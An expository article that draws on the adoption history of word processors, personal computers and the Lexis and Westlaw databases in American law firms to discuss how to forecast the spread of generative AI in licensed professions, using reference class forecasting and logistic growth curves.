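# Past office technologies as a guide to how fast AI spreads in licensed professions

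## How a forecast is made from past technologies

Licensed professions are occupations, such as law and medicine, that only people approved by a state or a professional body may practise. Over the past half century, their members have adopted word processors, research databases, email, electronic medical records and other tools. Forecasters now use the history of how these tools spread to estimate how quickly the same professions will adopt generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or other content on request. The spread of a technology through a population over time is called diffusion. Most of the evidence discussed here is American and concerns lawyers, with medicine as the second profession.

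Suppose that in early 2023 a forecaster has to estimate what share of American lawyers will use generative AI in 2026. ChatGPT is a few months old, so there is no trend to extend. The forecaster could study how good the models are, what law firms are planning, and what the bar might object to. Or the forecaster could set those details aside at first and ask how long earlier tools took to spread from a few lawyers to most of them.

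### The outside view

The case for starting a forecast with earlier technologies comes from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information about the case at hand, such as a new novel's plot and author, from distributional information about outcomes in similar cases, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, which makes their plans too optimistic. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces the same optimism to the inside view, which means basing a forecast on plans and scenarios. The alternative is the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases.

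The standard illustration is a textbook project that Kahneman led in Israel in the 1970s. After a year's work, the team members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about comparable teams at the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess of about two years. The book took eight years, but in *Beware the ‘inside view’* Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's range a fluke and no evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the details of the current case then justify an adjustment.

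The size of that adjustment depends on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. Say the past cases average 30% adoption after three years and the forecaster's hunch about AI is 70%. If similar hunches in the past had a correlation of 0.25 with actual outcomes, the corrected forecast moves a quarter of the way from the average to the hunch, which gives 40%. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had yet systematically tested their procedure.

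Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, turned the idea into a method called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the forecaster picks a set of similar past projects (the reference class), works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

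Reference class forecasting has a fairly good record in construction. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually improved cost forecasts, though in some studies it outperformed other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. They also cite a 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma, who found no statistically validated test of the method outside engineering. One of the better tests used data from 420 public buildings in Turkey. A forecaster of AI in law has perhaps half a dozen earlier tools to draw on, with patchy surveys for each, so the method's success with buildings gives only limited support for using it here.

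Someone who argues that AI will spread through law firms as email did is relying on one analogy, probably a familiar one, rather than taking an outside view. *The outside view*, a teaching text on decision-making, cites research on private equity investors in which forecasts based on a proper reference class were more accurate than those based on a few analogies the investor already knew.

### Which class?

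Generative AI for lawyers is office software, a research tool, a consumer product that people bring to work, and a machine that does part of the lawyer's own thinking. Each description points to different past technologies, which spread at different speeds.

A forecast of how fast AI will spread depends on which past technologies it is compared with, an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects most of the main theories of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. He proposed, in part, treating every probability as conditional. Fast adoption then has one probability given that AI is like office software and another given that it is like a research tool, and the two do not conflict. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which probability a person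 should act on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) describes how statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions made at once. These tools cannot settle an individual case, such as a forecast of AI adoption in law.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between the number of past cases and their similarity to the new one. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of forecasting a book's sales. All hardcover novels form a large but very mixed class. The same author's earlier books are a closer match, but there are few of them, and the new book may fall outside their range. Flyvbjerg warns that the choice is even harder for "new and unfamiliar technologies", and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

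Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects with nothing else in common become comparable when the forecaster predicts each one's percentage cost overrun instead of its cost in dollars. Similarly, forecasters can compare technologies by their growth rates instead of their numbers of users or sales.

### The logistic curve

Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. The common formula for it is the logistic curve:

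p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of people who use the tool in year t, and t0 is the year in which the share reaches one half. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is. To find k, take the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), and then their natural logarithm, the log-odds. The formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t0)

which is a straight line with slope k. Two surveys are therefore enough to calculate it. Imagine a dictation system that 20% of lawyers used in 2000 and 50% in 2003. The log-odds were ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386 in the first year and ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 in the second. They rose by 1.386 in three years, so k is about 0.46 a year.

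The same arithmetic gives the time a tool takes to go from 10% to 90% of its users. The log-odds rise from −2.197 at 10% to +2.197 at 90%, a difference of 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39/k years. For the dictation system, that is nine and a half years.

The forecaster can then apply the earlier technology's growth rate to AI. If 10% of lawyers use AI in 2023 (also an invented figure) and k is again 0.46, the log-odds rise from −2.197 to −0.811 by 2026, which means 31% of lawyers use it. The forecast would be 18% if the earlier technology had spread half as fast, and 64% if it had spread twice as fast.

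Small errors in the surveys cause large errors in k. If the true shares for the dictation system were 16% and 54%, each four points from the survey result, adoption would take about seven years to rise from 10% to 90%. If they were 24% and 46%, it would take thirteen.

The formula above also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. *Rate of adoption*, a short technical note, gives a more general version that replaces 100% with a ceiling K, so that ln(p / (K − p)) follows a straight line. If only 60% of lawyers would ever want the dictation system, the same two surveys give a k of 0.77 and a 2006 forecast of 59%, compared with 80% from the simpler formula. Two data points are not enough to determine which forecast is right.

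Collecting more data from the early years has limited value. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of transport policy, points out that a modeller needs observations from beyond the midpoint of the curve to determine its timescale, and by then a forecast is much less useful. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) adds that estimates of the ceiling are unstable when the history is short, and that a single smooth curve may not fit a technology that arrives in several waves. Generative AI is plausibly such a technology, since each generation of models can do work that the last could not. These problems are the reason to borrow k from older tools whose curves are complete, but the forecast then depends heavily on which tool is chosen. Grübler, in *Time for a Change*, measured the 10%-to-90% interval for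 several American technologies: cars took 12 years to replace horses, the canal network took 31 years to grow, and surfaced roads took 64.

All of those technologies succeeded. Grübler notes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters, citing more than a thousand nineteenth-century patents on devices to catch sparks from steam locomotives, none of which solved the problem. In the textbook story, the most alarming fact was that 40% of teams never finished. A reference class of word processors, email and research databases leaves out the equivalent failures, the office products that lawyers tried and dropped, so it probably makes adoption look faster and more certain than it was.

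### Why some tools spread faster

A forecaster with several precedents and several growth rates needs a reason to choose one. The usual source for that reason is the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers reported that five attributes of a new tool, as its potential users perceive them, explain 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast tools spread. Henderson (2018) applied these attributes to law in *Innovation Diffusion in the Legal Industry*.

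Relative advantage is how much better the tool seems than whatever it replaces. Henderson, a law professor who had also sold data products to lawyers, saw start-ups fail because they offered efficiency to firms that bill by the hour, where faster work means less revenue. Compatibility is how well the tool fits users' existing values, experience and needs. Complexity is how hard the tool is to understand and use, and it slows adoption. Trialability is whether users can try the tool on a small scale. Practical Law Company, a British seller of annotated legal forms, had no American customers when it opened in New York in 2007. Its sales staff found that the best pitch was to sit lawyers at a computer and let them use the product, and by 2013, 86% of the 200 highest-earning US firms were customers. Observability is how easily others can see the results. In a study of hybrid seed corn, most Iowa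 farmers waited until they saw better corn on a neighbour's land, and the average farmer adopted the seed six years after hearing of it.

Henderson's worked example comes from surgery. Ether became standard in hospitals within seven years of the first published reports in 1846. Antiseptic procedure, which Joseph Lister published in 1867, took a generation to become standard, although infection was killing up to half of patients after major operations. Henderson scored both on a scale from −3 to +3. The widest gaps were in the advantage to doctors (as opposed to patients) and in observability, where ether got +3 and antisepsis −3. The example is persuasive, but Henderson chose the scores already knowing how fast each practice had spread, while a forecaster has to choose them beforehand.

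Henderson forecast that AI would spread slowly in law because its advantage was hard to observe and the technology was very complex. That was reasonable for the products of 2017, which vendors sold to firms through long negotiations. But from late 2022 any lawyer could try ChatGPT free in a browser, so it scores quite differently on complexity and trialability. Such scores apply to a particular product at a particular time, and "AI" covers many products.

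Adoption speed also depends on who makes the decision. Henderson argues that organizations adopt more slowly than individuals. A person can choose to buy a smartphone and a chief executive can decide for a whole company, but a law partnership usually needs agreement among its partners. Such collective decisions are the slowest of Rogers's three types. A willing firm also needs willing clients. If 2.5% of firms are innovators and 16% of corporate clients are open to something untested, random pairing would match them only 0.4% of the time. Even after an organization decides to adopt, the loose structure that helps it take up new ideas tends to make it harder to put them to use. Henderson concedes that Rogers's model of organizations predicts much less well than the model built on the five attributes.

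### What counts as use

A survey of lawyers and a survey of law firms can give very different adoption figures for the same tool in the same year. If a lawyer drafts letters at home with a free chatbot and the firm has bought nothing, only the survey of lawyers will count that use.

A second distinction is between breadth, the share of people or firms that use a tool at all, and depth, the share of their work they use it for. If all lawyers do equal amounts of work, a tool that 80% of them use for 5% of their work handles 4% of the profession's work, while one that 20% use for half of their work handles 10%. Most surveys measure breadth, and forecasters usually fit the logistic curve to it, but depth may grow at a different rate or stall.

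Forecasts of AI in general show the same confusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters often appear to disagree because some predict what AI will be able to do, some predict when organizations will deploy it, and others predict when it will transform society. The question about lawyers in 2026 has no single answer until the forecaster specifies whom to count, what qualifies as use, and whether a person must have used AI once or must use it monthly or daily.

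### What a licence does

Iowa farmers didn't need a licence to plant hybrid corn, and people don't need one to buy a smartphone, but lawyers and doctors need one to practise. The licence lets them do work that others may not do. In return, they accept duties that a state or professional body can enforce, in the worst case by taking the licence away. Licensing therefore creates rules about who may do the work and rules about the duties of those who do it, and the two affect a new technology in different ways.

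Conduct rules govern how a professional works. A lawyer, for example, must be competent and keep clients' confidences, whatever tools they use. Such rules rarely forbid a technology, but they make the lawyer answerable for the result, which adds time spent checking it. They also create doubt until it is clear how an old duty applies to a new tool. Conduct rules would probably delay the start of the adoption curve or flatten it, and keep use shallow where checking takes as long as doing the work by hand.

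Other rules govern who may do the work. Most US states forbid providing legal services without a licence, known as the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Using software carefully is no defence, because the rules restrict who may provide the service. A company whose software advises the public directly may have to withdraw it, reduce it to blank forms, or sell it to lawyers. Medical rules similarly distinguish software that advises a doctor from software that would replace one. Such rules limit how widely a technology spreads more than how fast.

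Some rules fall between the two. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model code bars lawyers from going into legal business with people who are not lawyers. Henderson reports that every state had adopted it in some form. It is formally a rule of conduct, but it restricts who may own and build a legal service. Henderson thinks it slows innovation by keeping lawyers from partnering with engineers and software developers.

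Surveys of lawyers can detect the influence of conduct rules, because those rules bind lawyers. But they miss most of the effect of rules on who may practise, because they don't include people who ask a chatbot to draft a will instead of hiring a lawyer.

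## Word processors and personal computers in law offices

Professional rules did little to slow the word processor, so its history shows how fast lawyers adopt office equipment when the main obstacles are price, habit and training. Adoption looks faster if one counts firms rather than lawyers. Most American law firms had word processors by the early 1980s, but most lawyers had no computer on their own desks until about 1990.

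### Machines for typists

In the early 1970s "word processing" meant a way of organizing typists. IBM and the office-management press urged companies to move typing from personal secretaries to specialists in a central department. These departments usually used IBM's Magnetic Tape Selectric Typewriter, introduced in 1964. It recorded keystrokes on tape, let the operator correct mistakes, and retyped the page at about 175 words a minute. It cost $7,875 in 1972, and operators needed several months to become fully productive.

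Lexitron, a start-up, sold the first stand-alone word processor with a screen in 1972, and a year later Vydec brought out one that displayed a full page of text. A Vydec cost $18,000 in 1977. Wang Laboratories launched its Word Processor System in 1976, with menus simple enough for a secretary to learn quickly. The largest version let 14 workstations share files.

Law firms bought word processors eagerly because their documents were long and intricate and reused standard passages. Legal secretaries also earned more than most typists, so sparing them retyping saved more money. As early as 1970, one Boston firm replaced three tape typewriters with a minicomputer that could store a much larger library of standard paragraphs. By 1982, more than two-thirds of law firms had installed word-processing systems.

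In December of that year, however, Shuey (1982) wrote in *Legal Technology*, a column for Colorado lawyers, that automation's penetration of the legal market was "quite limited". Both descriptions could be right, because a firm needed only one word processor to count among the two-thirds, while Shuey was writing about office automation in general, including computers that might control overheads or bring in new business.

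Lawyers rarely used the word processors themselves. Friedmann (2004), in *Back to the Future*, a history of technology in large firms, describes Wang and similar machines running almost non-stop in central departments by 1979. A lawyer dictated a document or marked up a draft by hand, and an operator typed it in and returned a clean copy. Lawyers got new drafts much sooner than before, and legal practice sped up noticeably.

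This division of labour made economic sense. A firm could justify an $18,000 machine only by keeping it busy, and a lawyer who typed now and then would have left it idle for most of the day. A lawyer's time also cost far more than an operator's. Lawyers got faster drafts without learning anything new, so they had little reason to type. A firm could therefore use word processing heavily even if none of its lawyers did.

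### From Wang to WordPerfect

IBM released its Personal Computer in 1981. According to a chronology on LawNext, the blog of the legal journalist Robert Ambrogi, an IBM PC cost about $4,000 in 1982, when dedicated word processors with full screens had recently sold for $6,000 to $16,000. A good printer added a lot to the bill. Hewlett-Packard's first LaserJet, which the chronology calls the first "affordable" laser printer, cost $3,495 in 1984.

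Early PCs were cheaper than dedicated word processors and could also run spreadsheets and databases. By the mid-1980s many companies preferred them, although they were no better for word processing. Their programs mostly imitated the dedicated machines and had worse manuals. WordPerfect, which began in 1980 as a program for a Data General minicomputer, became the leading word-processing software in 1986. IBM discontinued its dedicated machine, the Displaywriter, the same year.

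At first this changed the equipment more than it changed who used it. Some adventurous lawyers learned to type their own documents, but PCs were expensive, so firms rationed them. Friedmann recalls that some firms asked lawyers what they would do with a PC and gave one only to those with the best answers. In 1987 IBM still sold law firms separate packages for lawyers ($1,991) and secretaries ($1,921).

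Local networks, internal email and Windows then made computers more useful to lawyers. Networks, which spread quickly from about 1985, let PCs share files and printers and exchange internal email. Windows 3.1, which Microsoft released in 1992, spared users from memorizing typed commands, though law firms switched to it later than other businesses, partly because of the cost. By then some firms were already buying computers on a large scale. In 1989, Mayer, Brown & Platt ordered 1,000 networked workstations for seven offices.

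### Computers on lawyers' desks

The best yearly record comes from Chicago-Kent College of Law's survey of the 500 largest American firms. Shiels, in *Technology Update*, reports that 7% of these firms' lawyers had a workstation on their own desks in 1986, mostly terminals connected to a central computer. The share rose to 33% in 1989, passed 50% around 1990, and reached 88% in 1995, by which time the workstations were PCs on the firm's network. Shiels gives the response rate only as "over twenty percent", so firms with an interest in computers may be overrepresented. The figures also don't show how many lawyers used the computers on their desks.

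According to American Bar Association (ABA) surveys reported by LawNext, 59% of small-firm lawyers used PCs in 1990, though only 3% used email. In 1995, 87% of solo and small-firm lawyers used PCs. The two groups may not match exactly, since the 1990 figure does not mention solo lawyers.

Large firms had far more money for equipment, yet their lawyers were apparently no further ahead in using PCs. Lawyers in large firms could probably do without a PC for longer because they had a typing department, while a lawyer in a two-person office often had to share one secretary or do their own typing. The comparison is rough because the survey questions differed.

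In a 2002 ABA survey of more than 3,000 members in private practice, over 98% used a computer for work, LawNext reported. That figure includes lawyers who used one only lightly. In a 2003 survey reported in *Computer Usage by Michigan Lawyers* (Brickner 2004), about 71% of Michigan lawyers used their office PC constantly and 19% daily, while one in ten used it occasionally or never. Daily use was about 95% among the youngest lawyers and between 60% and 80% among those with 30 years or more in practice.

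Most of this use was fairly basic. When Michigan lawyers ranked their computer applications, 56% put creating work product first. Only 3% chose document assembly, in which software builds a document from stored clauses and the answers to a set of questions. Large firms had also been slow to adopt such software. According to Shiels, nearly nine in ten of their lawyers had computers by 1995, but only 33% of the firms had advanced document generators, up from 14% in 1990.

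### What happened to the secretaries

Cheap PCs brought typing back to secretaries' desks in the 1980s and then, increasingly, to the lawyers themselves. The promoters of word processing had expected typing to move permanently from ordinary offices to central departments.

In a case study in the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987), Mary Murphree found that new equipment could make a secretary's work more or less challenging, depending largely on how many bosses she served. In the same volume, Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt examined clerical employment in the whole economy from 1940 to the early 1980s. They found that growth had slowed, probably permanently, but in most cases they could not identify technology as the reason.

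Larger changes came after lawyers began to type. Legal Times' *The Future of Legal Secretaries* (2003) reported that many firms had increased the number of lawyers per secretary, and listed lawyers doing their own typing as one way technology had changed the secretary's job. The Association of Legal Administrators' *Creating a New Vision for Attorney Support at Law Firms* describes a later stage, when many firms had gone from one secretary per lawyer to one for every six or seven.

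Secretaries did more than type, which may be why the job outlasted many predictions of its end. Batlan (2010), in *If you become his second wife, you are a fool*, surveyed legal secretaries in 2009, when the belief that they were becoming obsolete was already decades old. Many by then worked for several lawyers at once. Law21's *The secretarial canary in the law firm coal mine* (2013) argued that firms were cutting these jobs because lawyers saw secretaries as clerical helpers and overlooked their work organizing a lawyer's day. The sequence suggests that secretaries' jobs depended less on when a firm bought its first word processor than on when its lawyers started using one, which could be twenty or more years later.

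### Why professional rules hardly mattered

A lawyer who signed a contract or a brief in 1965 was responsible for every word in it, no matter who had typed it. That was still true after the firm bought a Wang word processor. The machine changed how the office produced documents, but the lawyer still chose the words and read the result, and needed no new skill to check a printout.

Word processors didn't affect the other main duties either. The same employees still typed confidential letters in the same building. The ban on unauthorized practice didn't apply, because the firm's lawyers still advised the client. A will-writing program that went on sale to the public for $50 in 1983 was different because its users had no lawyer.

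The evidence that rules caused no delay is mostly a lack of complaints about them. Friedmann discusses the cost of PCs, the need for training and support, and the trouble of sharing files, but does not mention ethics rules as an obstacle. In the Michigan survey that Brickner describes, the most common problem with new technology was a lack of time to research and introduce it (26% of answers), followed by a lack of training or in-house knowledge (23%). Resistance from senior lawyers or staff accounted for 8%. Lawyers could choose from five kinds of problem, and professional rules were not among them. The survey therefore shows only that its designers did not expect rules to be a leading complaint, not that rules were harmless.

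Even though regulation posed few obstacles, almost twenty years passed between Wang's 1976 machine and the surveys that found nearly nine in ten lawyers had computers. Slow adoption in a licensed profession therefore doesn't by itself show that the profession's rules are holding a technology back. The case is less useful for predicting how conduct rules will affect the use of generative AI, because an AI system composes some of the words, and a careful lawyer has to check facts, citations and reasoning that a typist would never have supplied.

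### Did word processing make the profession grow?

Some writers use the same history to predict how AI will affect the number of lawyers. Dorna Moini, chief executive of the legal software company Gavel, argues that word processors helped the profession expand. By her account, the first word-processing program appeared in 1976, and most law firms had one by the end of the decade. Secretaries feared for their jobs, but the number of American lawyers rose by 76% in the 1970s, from 326,000 to 574,000. She attributes the increase to faster drafting, which let each lawyer take on more matters. Gavel sells document automation and an AI assistant to lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that such tools enlarge the profession.

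The numbers are genuine, and Legal News reports the same ones from the ABA's national count. But that count relies on state bars and licensing agencies, which sometimes change their reporting standards, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows*. In *American Lawyers in the 1980s*, Curran (1986) used earlier statistical reports to get a total of 355,242 lawyers for 1970 and a national directory of lawyers to get 542,205 for 1980. That 53% increase is still more than twice the 24% growth of the 1960s.

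The timing is a bigger problem for Moini's argument. New lawyers had normally spent three years in law school, so most of those who joined the bar in the 1970s had chosen law before 1976. Curran finds that admissions to the bar began a long climb in 1964 and rose sharply in 1972 and 1973. In early 1975, the three pioneers of screen-based word processors had installed only about 2,000 machines in law firms and elsewhere. IBM's tape and card typewriters were much more common, with about 150,000 in use by 1976. Counting them would move the start of word processing back a few years, but it would still be hard to explain why students were already crowding into law schools in the 1960s.

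Law school enrolment grew in the 1960s and 1970s. The Faculty Lounge's *Historical Data* (2013) lists 51,079 law students in 1964–65 and 78,018 in 1970–71. Marquette University Law School's *Looking at the Increase in the Number of Law Schools* reports that enrolment grew by 80% in the 1960s and 86% in the 1970s, when the number of accredited schools rose from 144 to 169.

Law school expansion made the profession's rapid growth possible, and Curran offers several reasons why so many people wanted to join. The baby-boom generation was reaching adulthood, though admissions after 1963 were higher than the population's age would predict, and the gap widened after 1971. The Vietnam War had made some people postpone their careers, which accounts for part of the jump in the early 1970s. Women were also entering the profession in large numbers for the first time. Their share of all lawyers rose from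 2.8% in 1970 to 8.1% in 1980, and they accounted for nearly a fifth of the decade's net growth.

Demand for lawyers' work grew as well. In *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, Reshef and Slattery (2026) calculate that lawyers' pay rose by 60% relative to other workers' between 1970 and 1990, while the legal industry's share of employment more than doubled. If only the supply of graduates had grown, pay would have fallen. They attribute the demand to the wave of civil rights, environmental, safety and consumer laws that began in the mid-1960s, to uncertainty about what new laws meant, and to statutes that make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer. The number of those statutes rose from 58 to 184. After Congress added such a provision to trademark law in 1975, trademark filings more than doubled.

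Reshef and Slattery also reject the theory that lawyers benefited from a general rise in demand for skilled workers caused by new technology. Lawyers' employment and pay were flat before 1970, jumped until 1990 and then levelled off. Computers were still spreading among lawyers in the 1990s, so if the theory were right, employment and pay should have kept rising. This evidence is indirect, and word processors may well have helped firms cope with the extra work. But the growth of the 1970s gives little reason to expect that AI will increase the number of lawyers.

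Moini also cites office and administrative support jobs, which peaked at 12.7% of American employment in 1980, as a sign that word processing expanded demand for professional services. The timing counts against her argument, because the peak came a year before the IBM PC and the share was lower in the years when word processing reached most offices.

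## Legal research databases, from the Ohio bar project to Lexis and Westlaw

Research databases changed how lawyers found the law. Mistakes in this work could be more serious than mistakes in word processing, since a lawyer who missed the leading case might lose. The Ohio State Bar Association started the project that became Lexis, and professional rules did little to obstruct it. Online research still took roughly two decades from its commercial launch in 1973 to become routine, mainly because it was expensive, covered few states at first and needed special equipment.

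### A bar association's project

American lawyers spend much of their research time looking for precedents, meaning earlier decisions on similar facts or the same rule. In *Computerized Research in the Law*, a guide for state attorneys general, Stewart (1976) put the number of decisions at more than 3 million, with about 30,000 new ones each year.

Computer searching of legal texts began in Pennsylvania in the late 1950s, when the state's legislators wanted to replace the phrase "retarded child" with "exceptional child" and had to find every use of it in the health laws. *Let there be LITE* (Bing, 2010) recounts that John Horty, a professor who was compiling a manual of hospital law, twice hired students to read through the statutes and was unhappy with the results both times. Horty then had a computer build an alphabetical list of every word in the statutes, with its locations, so the list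 could be used to find any other word too. ABA members saw the system demonstrated at a conference in 1960.

The Ohio State Bar Association began its own project in 1964. *From Research to Search*, an MIT dissertation by Reiss Sorokin (2024), tells the project's history. After three years of study, the association set up a non-profit company, Ohio Bar Automated Research (OBAR), which hired Data Corporation of Dayton to build a system. OBAR had a working service by 1969, with consoles in law firms, libraries and government offices. The Mead Corporation, a paper company, bought Data Corporation, paid for further development, and relaunched the system as Lexis in 1973.

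According to MIT SHASS's *Investigating the intersection of law and technology*, a profile of Reiss Sorokin, the Ohio lawyers wanted to lower the cost of legal services and help small firms compete with large ones, which had bigger libraries and more research staff. But a national service needed customers who could pay. Reiss Sorokin concludes that Lexis succeeded as a product only by cutting ties with the organized bar and giving up its social aims. The University of Minnesota's *2024 Tomash Fellow Lecture with Alex Reiss-Sorokin* (2024) describes the resulting service as better suited to large firms' needs and budgets.

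Reiss Sorokin also argues that nobody could automate legal research until it had become a separate task. Three developments separated it from other legal work. Manuals and courses, which had mostly described the types of law book, began to teach research as a systematic method. Firms grew and divided up their work. Women and office machines entered law offices, which changed who did which tasks. Once lawyers could hand research to someone else, they could imagine handing it to a computer. If this is right, a forecaster should expect automation to begin with work that lawyers already delegate.

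### Words instead of headings

Before computers, lawyers relied on editors to organize cases. At West Publishing, the dominant publisher of court decisions, editors wrote a short summary, or headnote, for each point of law in a decision and filed it under a numbered heading called a key number. West then printed the headnotes in key-number order in books called digests. A lawyer found the right heading, read the headnotes under it, and took the promising cases off the shelf.

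Full-text search didn't need the headings, because typists entered whole decisions and the computer indexed every word except about a hundred common ones such as "the". Stewart gives the example of a lawyer who wants to argue that a client's bail is too high. A search of New York law for "habeas corpus", the procedure for challenging a detention, finds 1,638 cases. Adding "bail" reduces them to 67. Requiring "excessive" or "unreasonable" within five words of "bail" leaves eight, and the first appears to address exactly this issue.

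Editors' indexes and full-text searches missed different cases. In 1952 Congress required patentable inventions to be "non-obvious", and most later patent infringement cases had to address this requirement. Stewart reports that in 1966 no legal index had a heading for it. A word search would have found those cases in seconds. But an editor might file a malpractice decision under "captain of the ship doctrine" even though the judge had used none of those words, and a lawyer who searched the full text for the phrase would miss it.

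West launched Westlaw in 1975 with only the headnotes written by its editors. Voedisch (2015), one of the system's developers, explains in *WESTLAW ... an early history* that judges describe the same point of law in many different ways, while West's editors used fairly consistent language, so a search of headnotes ought to find more of the relevant cases.

The Federal Judicial Center's *An Evaluation of Computer Assisted Legal Research Systems for Federal Court Applications* (1977) compared a full-text system with a headnote system in working courts. The report does not name the systems, but the descriptions match Lexis and Westlaw. The headnote system accepted questions in ordinary English and ranked the results by likely relevance. The full-text system searched only for the exact words entered and listed the newest cases first within each court. Where court staff could choose, they used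 the full-text system three to nine times as much as the headnote system.

According to Bing, lawyers wanted the authentic text from the beginning because they argue about the wording of statutes and decisions. In chemistry or medicine, by contrast, an abstract can convey most of what a paper found.

West added the full text of cases in January 1978, and Voedisch thinks that starting without it set the company back by nearly five years. The editors' summaries and headnotes were still valuable. By West's own count, including them in the search increased the number of cases found by 15%. Lawyers at the Justice Department, which had its own search system, also often used West's headnotes, according to Coopers & Lybrand's *An Analysis of the Justice Retrieval and Inquiry System (JURIS)* (1979).

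### Doubts about the computer

Many lawyers in the 1970s refused to use Lexis because they thought keyboards were for secretaries, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Early users also complained of breakdowns and poor screens, though Stewart reports that both problems had almost disappeared by 1976.

Doubts about accuracy were harder to remove. Reiss Sorokin uses call reports and letters from the 1970s to study disputes among OBAR's early users over whether they could trust its results. The system's promoters described the computer as an objective machine that followed instructions, but also as sophisticated enough to hold a conversation. Ward (1972), in *The Computers Are Coming!*, told Colorado lawyers that they could now question a machine in their own language, though in practice they had to guess which words a judge had used.

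A computer would reliably find every case containing the words a lawyer typed, but the lawyer could not tell which relevant cases used other words. Some relevant cases might also be missing from the database. Stewart counted more than a hundred articles on the subject over 15 years, almost all of them strongly for or against. He thought the useful comparison was whether a computer or books were more likely to give a satisfactory result. He expected the computer to do better usually if the researchers were equally skilled, but he had no direct test to cite.

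Mead staged a contest between Lexis and the Supreme Court's law clerks, and Lexis found more relevant cases. The contest was good publicity, but the Federal Judicial Center's evaluation is better evidence. Users estimated that each full-text session saved about 90 minutes and each headnote session about 35. Most of the Center's other measures also showed that the systems saved time, although for some problems neither was faster than books. The Center concluded that the time saved did not justify the cost. It still recommended 17 full-text terminals because users believed the system helped them find cases they might otherwise have missed.

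These doubts were about what a search left out. Anything the search did find was a real decision that a lawyer could read and check in a book. Generative AI adds another kind of error, because it can cite a case that does not exist.

### How fast use grew

Lexis's sales quadrupled from $3.9 million in 1975 to $15.8 million in 1978, then doubled to $31.9 million in 1980, according to LawNext. Lexis reported nearly 270,000 users in 1990, more than 621,000 in 1992 and 707,000 in 1995.

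These figures are a poor measure of adoption by lawyers. Sales can grow because prices rise or existing customers search more, and Mead had also added Nexis, a news database, in 1979. LawNext does not define "users", but they probably included law students, accountants, journalists and others who did not practise law. Dividing the number of users by the roughly 900,000 lawyers in the United States in 1995 would give almost 80%, but the true share of lawyers who used Lexis could have been much lower.

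The user counts can be misleading. The three figures lie almost exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 710,000 users and a growth rate k of about 1.2 a year, which would mean a rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in less than four years. But on that curve, Lexis would have had two or three users in 1980, when it sold $31.9 million worth of service. The sudden rise after 1990 may partly reflect a change in whom the company counted.

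Records from individual offices show more clearly how much lawyers used the system. The Ohio attorney general's office had subscribed since 1969 and kept a terminal in its library. By the mid-1970s, after six years, more than 180 lawyers and interns were eligible to use it, but only about 50 of them, less than 30%, did so regularly. The office spent about $1,600 a month for less than 14 hours of use, which came to only about a quarter of an hour a month for each regular user.

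Use also varied greatly between similar offices. The Federal Judicial Center's 1977 evaluation found that one appellate judge's law clerks used the full-text system about five times as much as another's at the same site. One judge's clerks averaged a few minutes a month, and the clerks who replaced them averaged two to three hours. Ebersole's *Emergence of Computer-Assisted Research as an Established Legal Tool*, published the same year, had a title that reasonably described organizations with a terminal, but most lawyers' daily work had hardly changed.

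Lawyers recognized the name Lexis before they routinely used the database. In 1987 Mead sued Toyota over the name of its new Lexus cars, and showed that 76% of attorneys associated "Lexis" with the database. The share who used it was probably no higher, since some lawyers would have known of Lexis without ever searching it. By 1998, according to Above the Law, lawyers and judges widely used computerized research.

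### What helped it spread

H. Donald Wilson, who led Lexis's development, responded to lawyers' reluctance by giving law students free or very cheap access, hoping they would want to keep using it once they were in practice. One large Ohio firm trained law students to run searches for its lawyers, and Stewart reports that the students eventually won over many of the lawyers.

Lexis reached firms in a similar way through the federal courts. Young lawyers who used it as judges' clerks asked for it in their next jobs, often at large firms. Voedisch considered this such an advantage for Lexis that West sought the federal courts' contract, which it won in 1982, and then made a major effort in law schools in 1983. Training students changes a profession slowly, however, because each year's graduates are a small share of all lawyers and new recruits rarely control a firm's budget.

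Equipment was another obstacle. Lexis originally required Mead's own terminal. West began offering access over ordinary telephone lines in 1979 and helped makers of office equipment connect their word processors to Westlaw. Small firms could then use Westlaw on machines they already owned, at lower prices. By Voedisch's account, Mead dismissed these firms as too poor to be worth pursuing, but in 1983 it made Lexis available on the IBM PC.

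A database's coverage mattered as much as its convenience. At first, Lexis offered Ohio and New York law and some federal material. By 1976 it had added Missouri and small demonstration collections for Texas and Illinois, whose cases went back only to 1971 and 1972. Elsewhere, lawyers researching state law still needed the books. West decided in 1979 to add older cases for all 50 states, and by 1984 its customers could search every state at once. The value of a subscription therefore rose greatly while lawyers were deciding whether to buy one.

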